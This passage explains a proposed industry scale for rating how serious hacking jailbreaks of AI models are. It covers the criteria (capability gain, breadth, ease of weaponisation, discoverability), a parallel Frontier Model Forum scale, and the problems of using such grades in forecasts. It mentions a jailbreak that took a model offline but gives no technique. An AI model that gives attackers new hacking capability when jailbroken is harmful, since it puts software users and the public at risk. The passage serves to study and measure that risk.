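Until mid-2026 the AI industry had no agreed equivalent, which is partly why Anthropic and the US government could look at the same jailbreak of Fable 5 and draw opposite conclusions. Anthropic then began drafting a scale for hacking jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published an early version at the start of July, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported. The levels run from CJS-0, which is for information only, to CJS-4, which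 is critical, and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score four things:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different hacking tasks it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique

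The total sets a minimum level, which graders can raise if, for example, no quick fix exists or the jailbreak has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because attackers can already find the flaw with any scanner.

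By this reasoning, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would score at or near the bottom, because much weaker models could do what it unlocked. That result suits Anthropic, but the principle is sensible because a jailbreak that gives criminals nothing new does little harm.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own scale for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the scale covers capability gain, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, which closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had welcomed Anthropic's draft in August and called for similar work on other catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons. But a common scale won't address their main complaint if each developer keeps grading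 jailbreaks of its own models.

Forecasters could now replace "no universal jailbreak" with "no jailbreak graded CJS-3 or higher during 2029". This would be easier to judge, but it could come true just because other tools caught up. Suppose a jailbreak lets people use a closed model for attacks that no other tool makes possible, and graders rate it CJS-4. Six months later, anyone can download an open-weight model that does the same. A new jailbreak of the closed model for the same attacks would then be graded CJS-0, even though far more people could carry them out. To avoid this, a forecaster should have the graders compare each jailbreak with the tools available on the day of the forecast.
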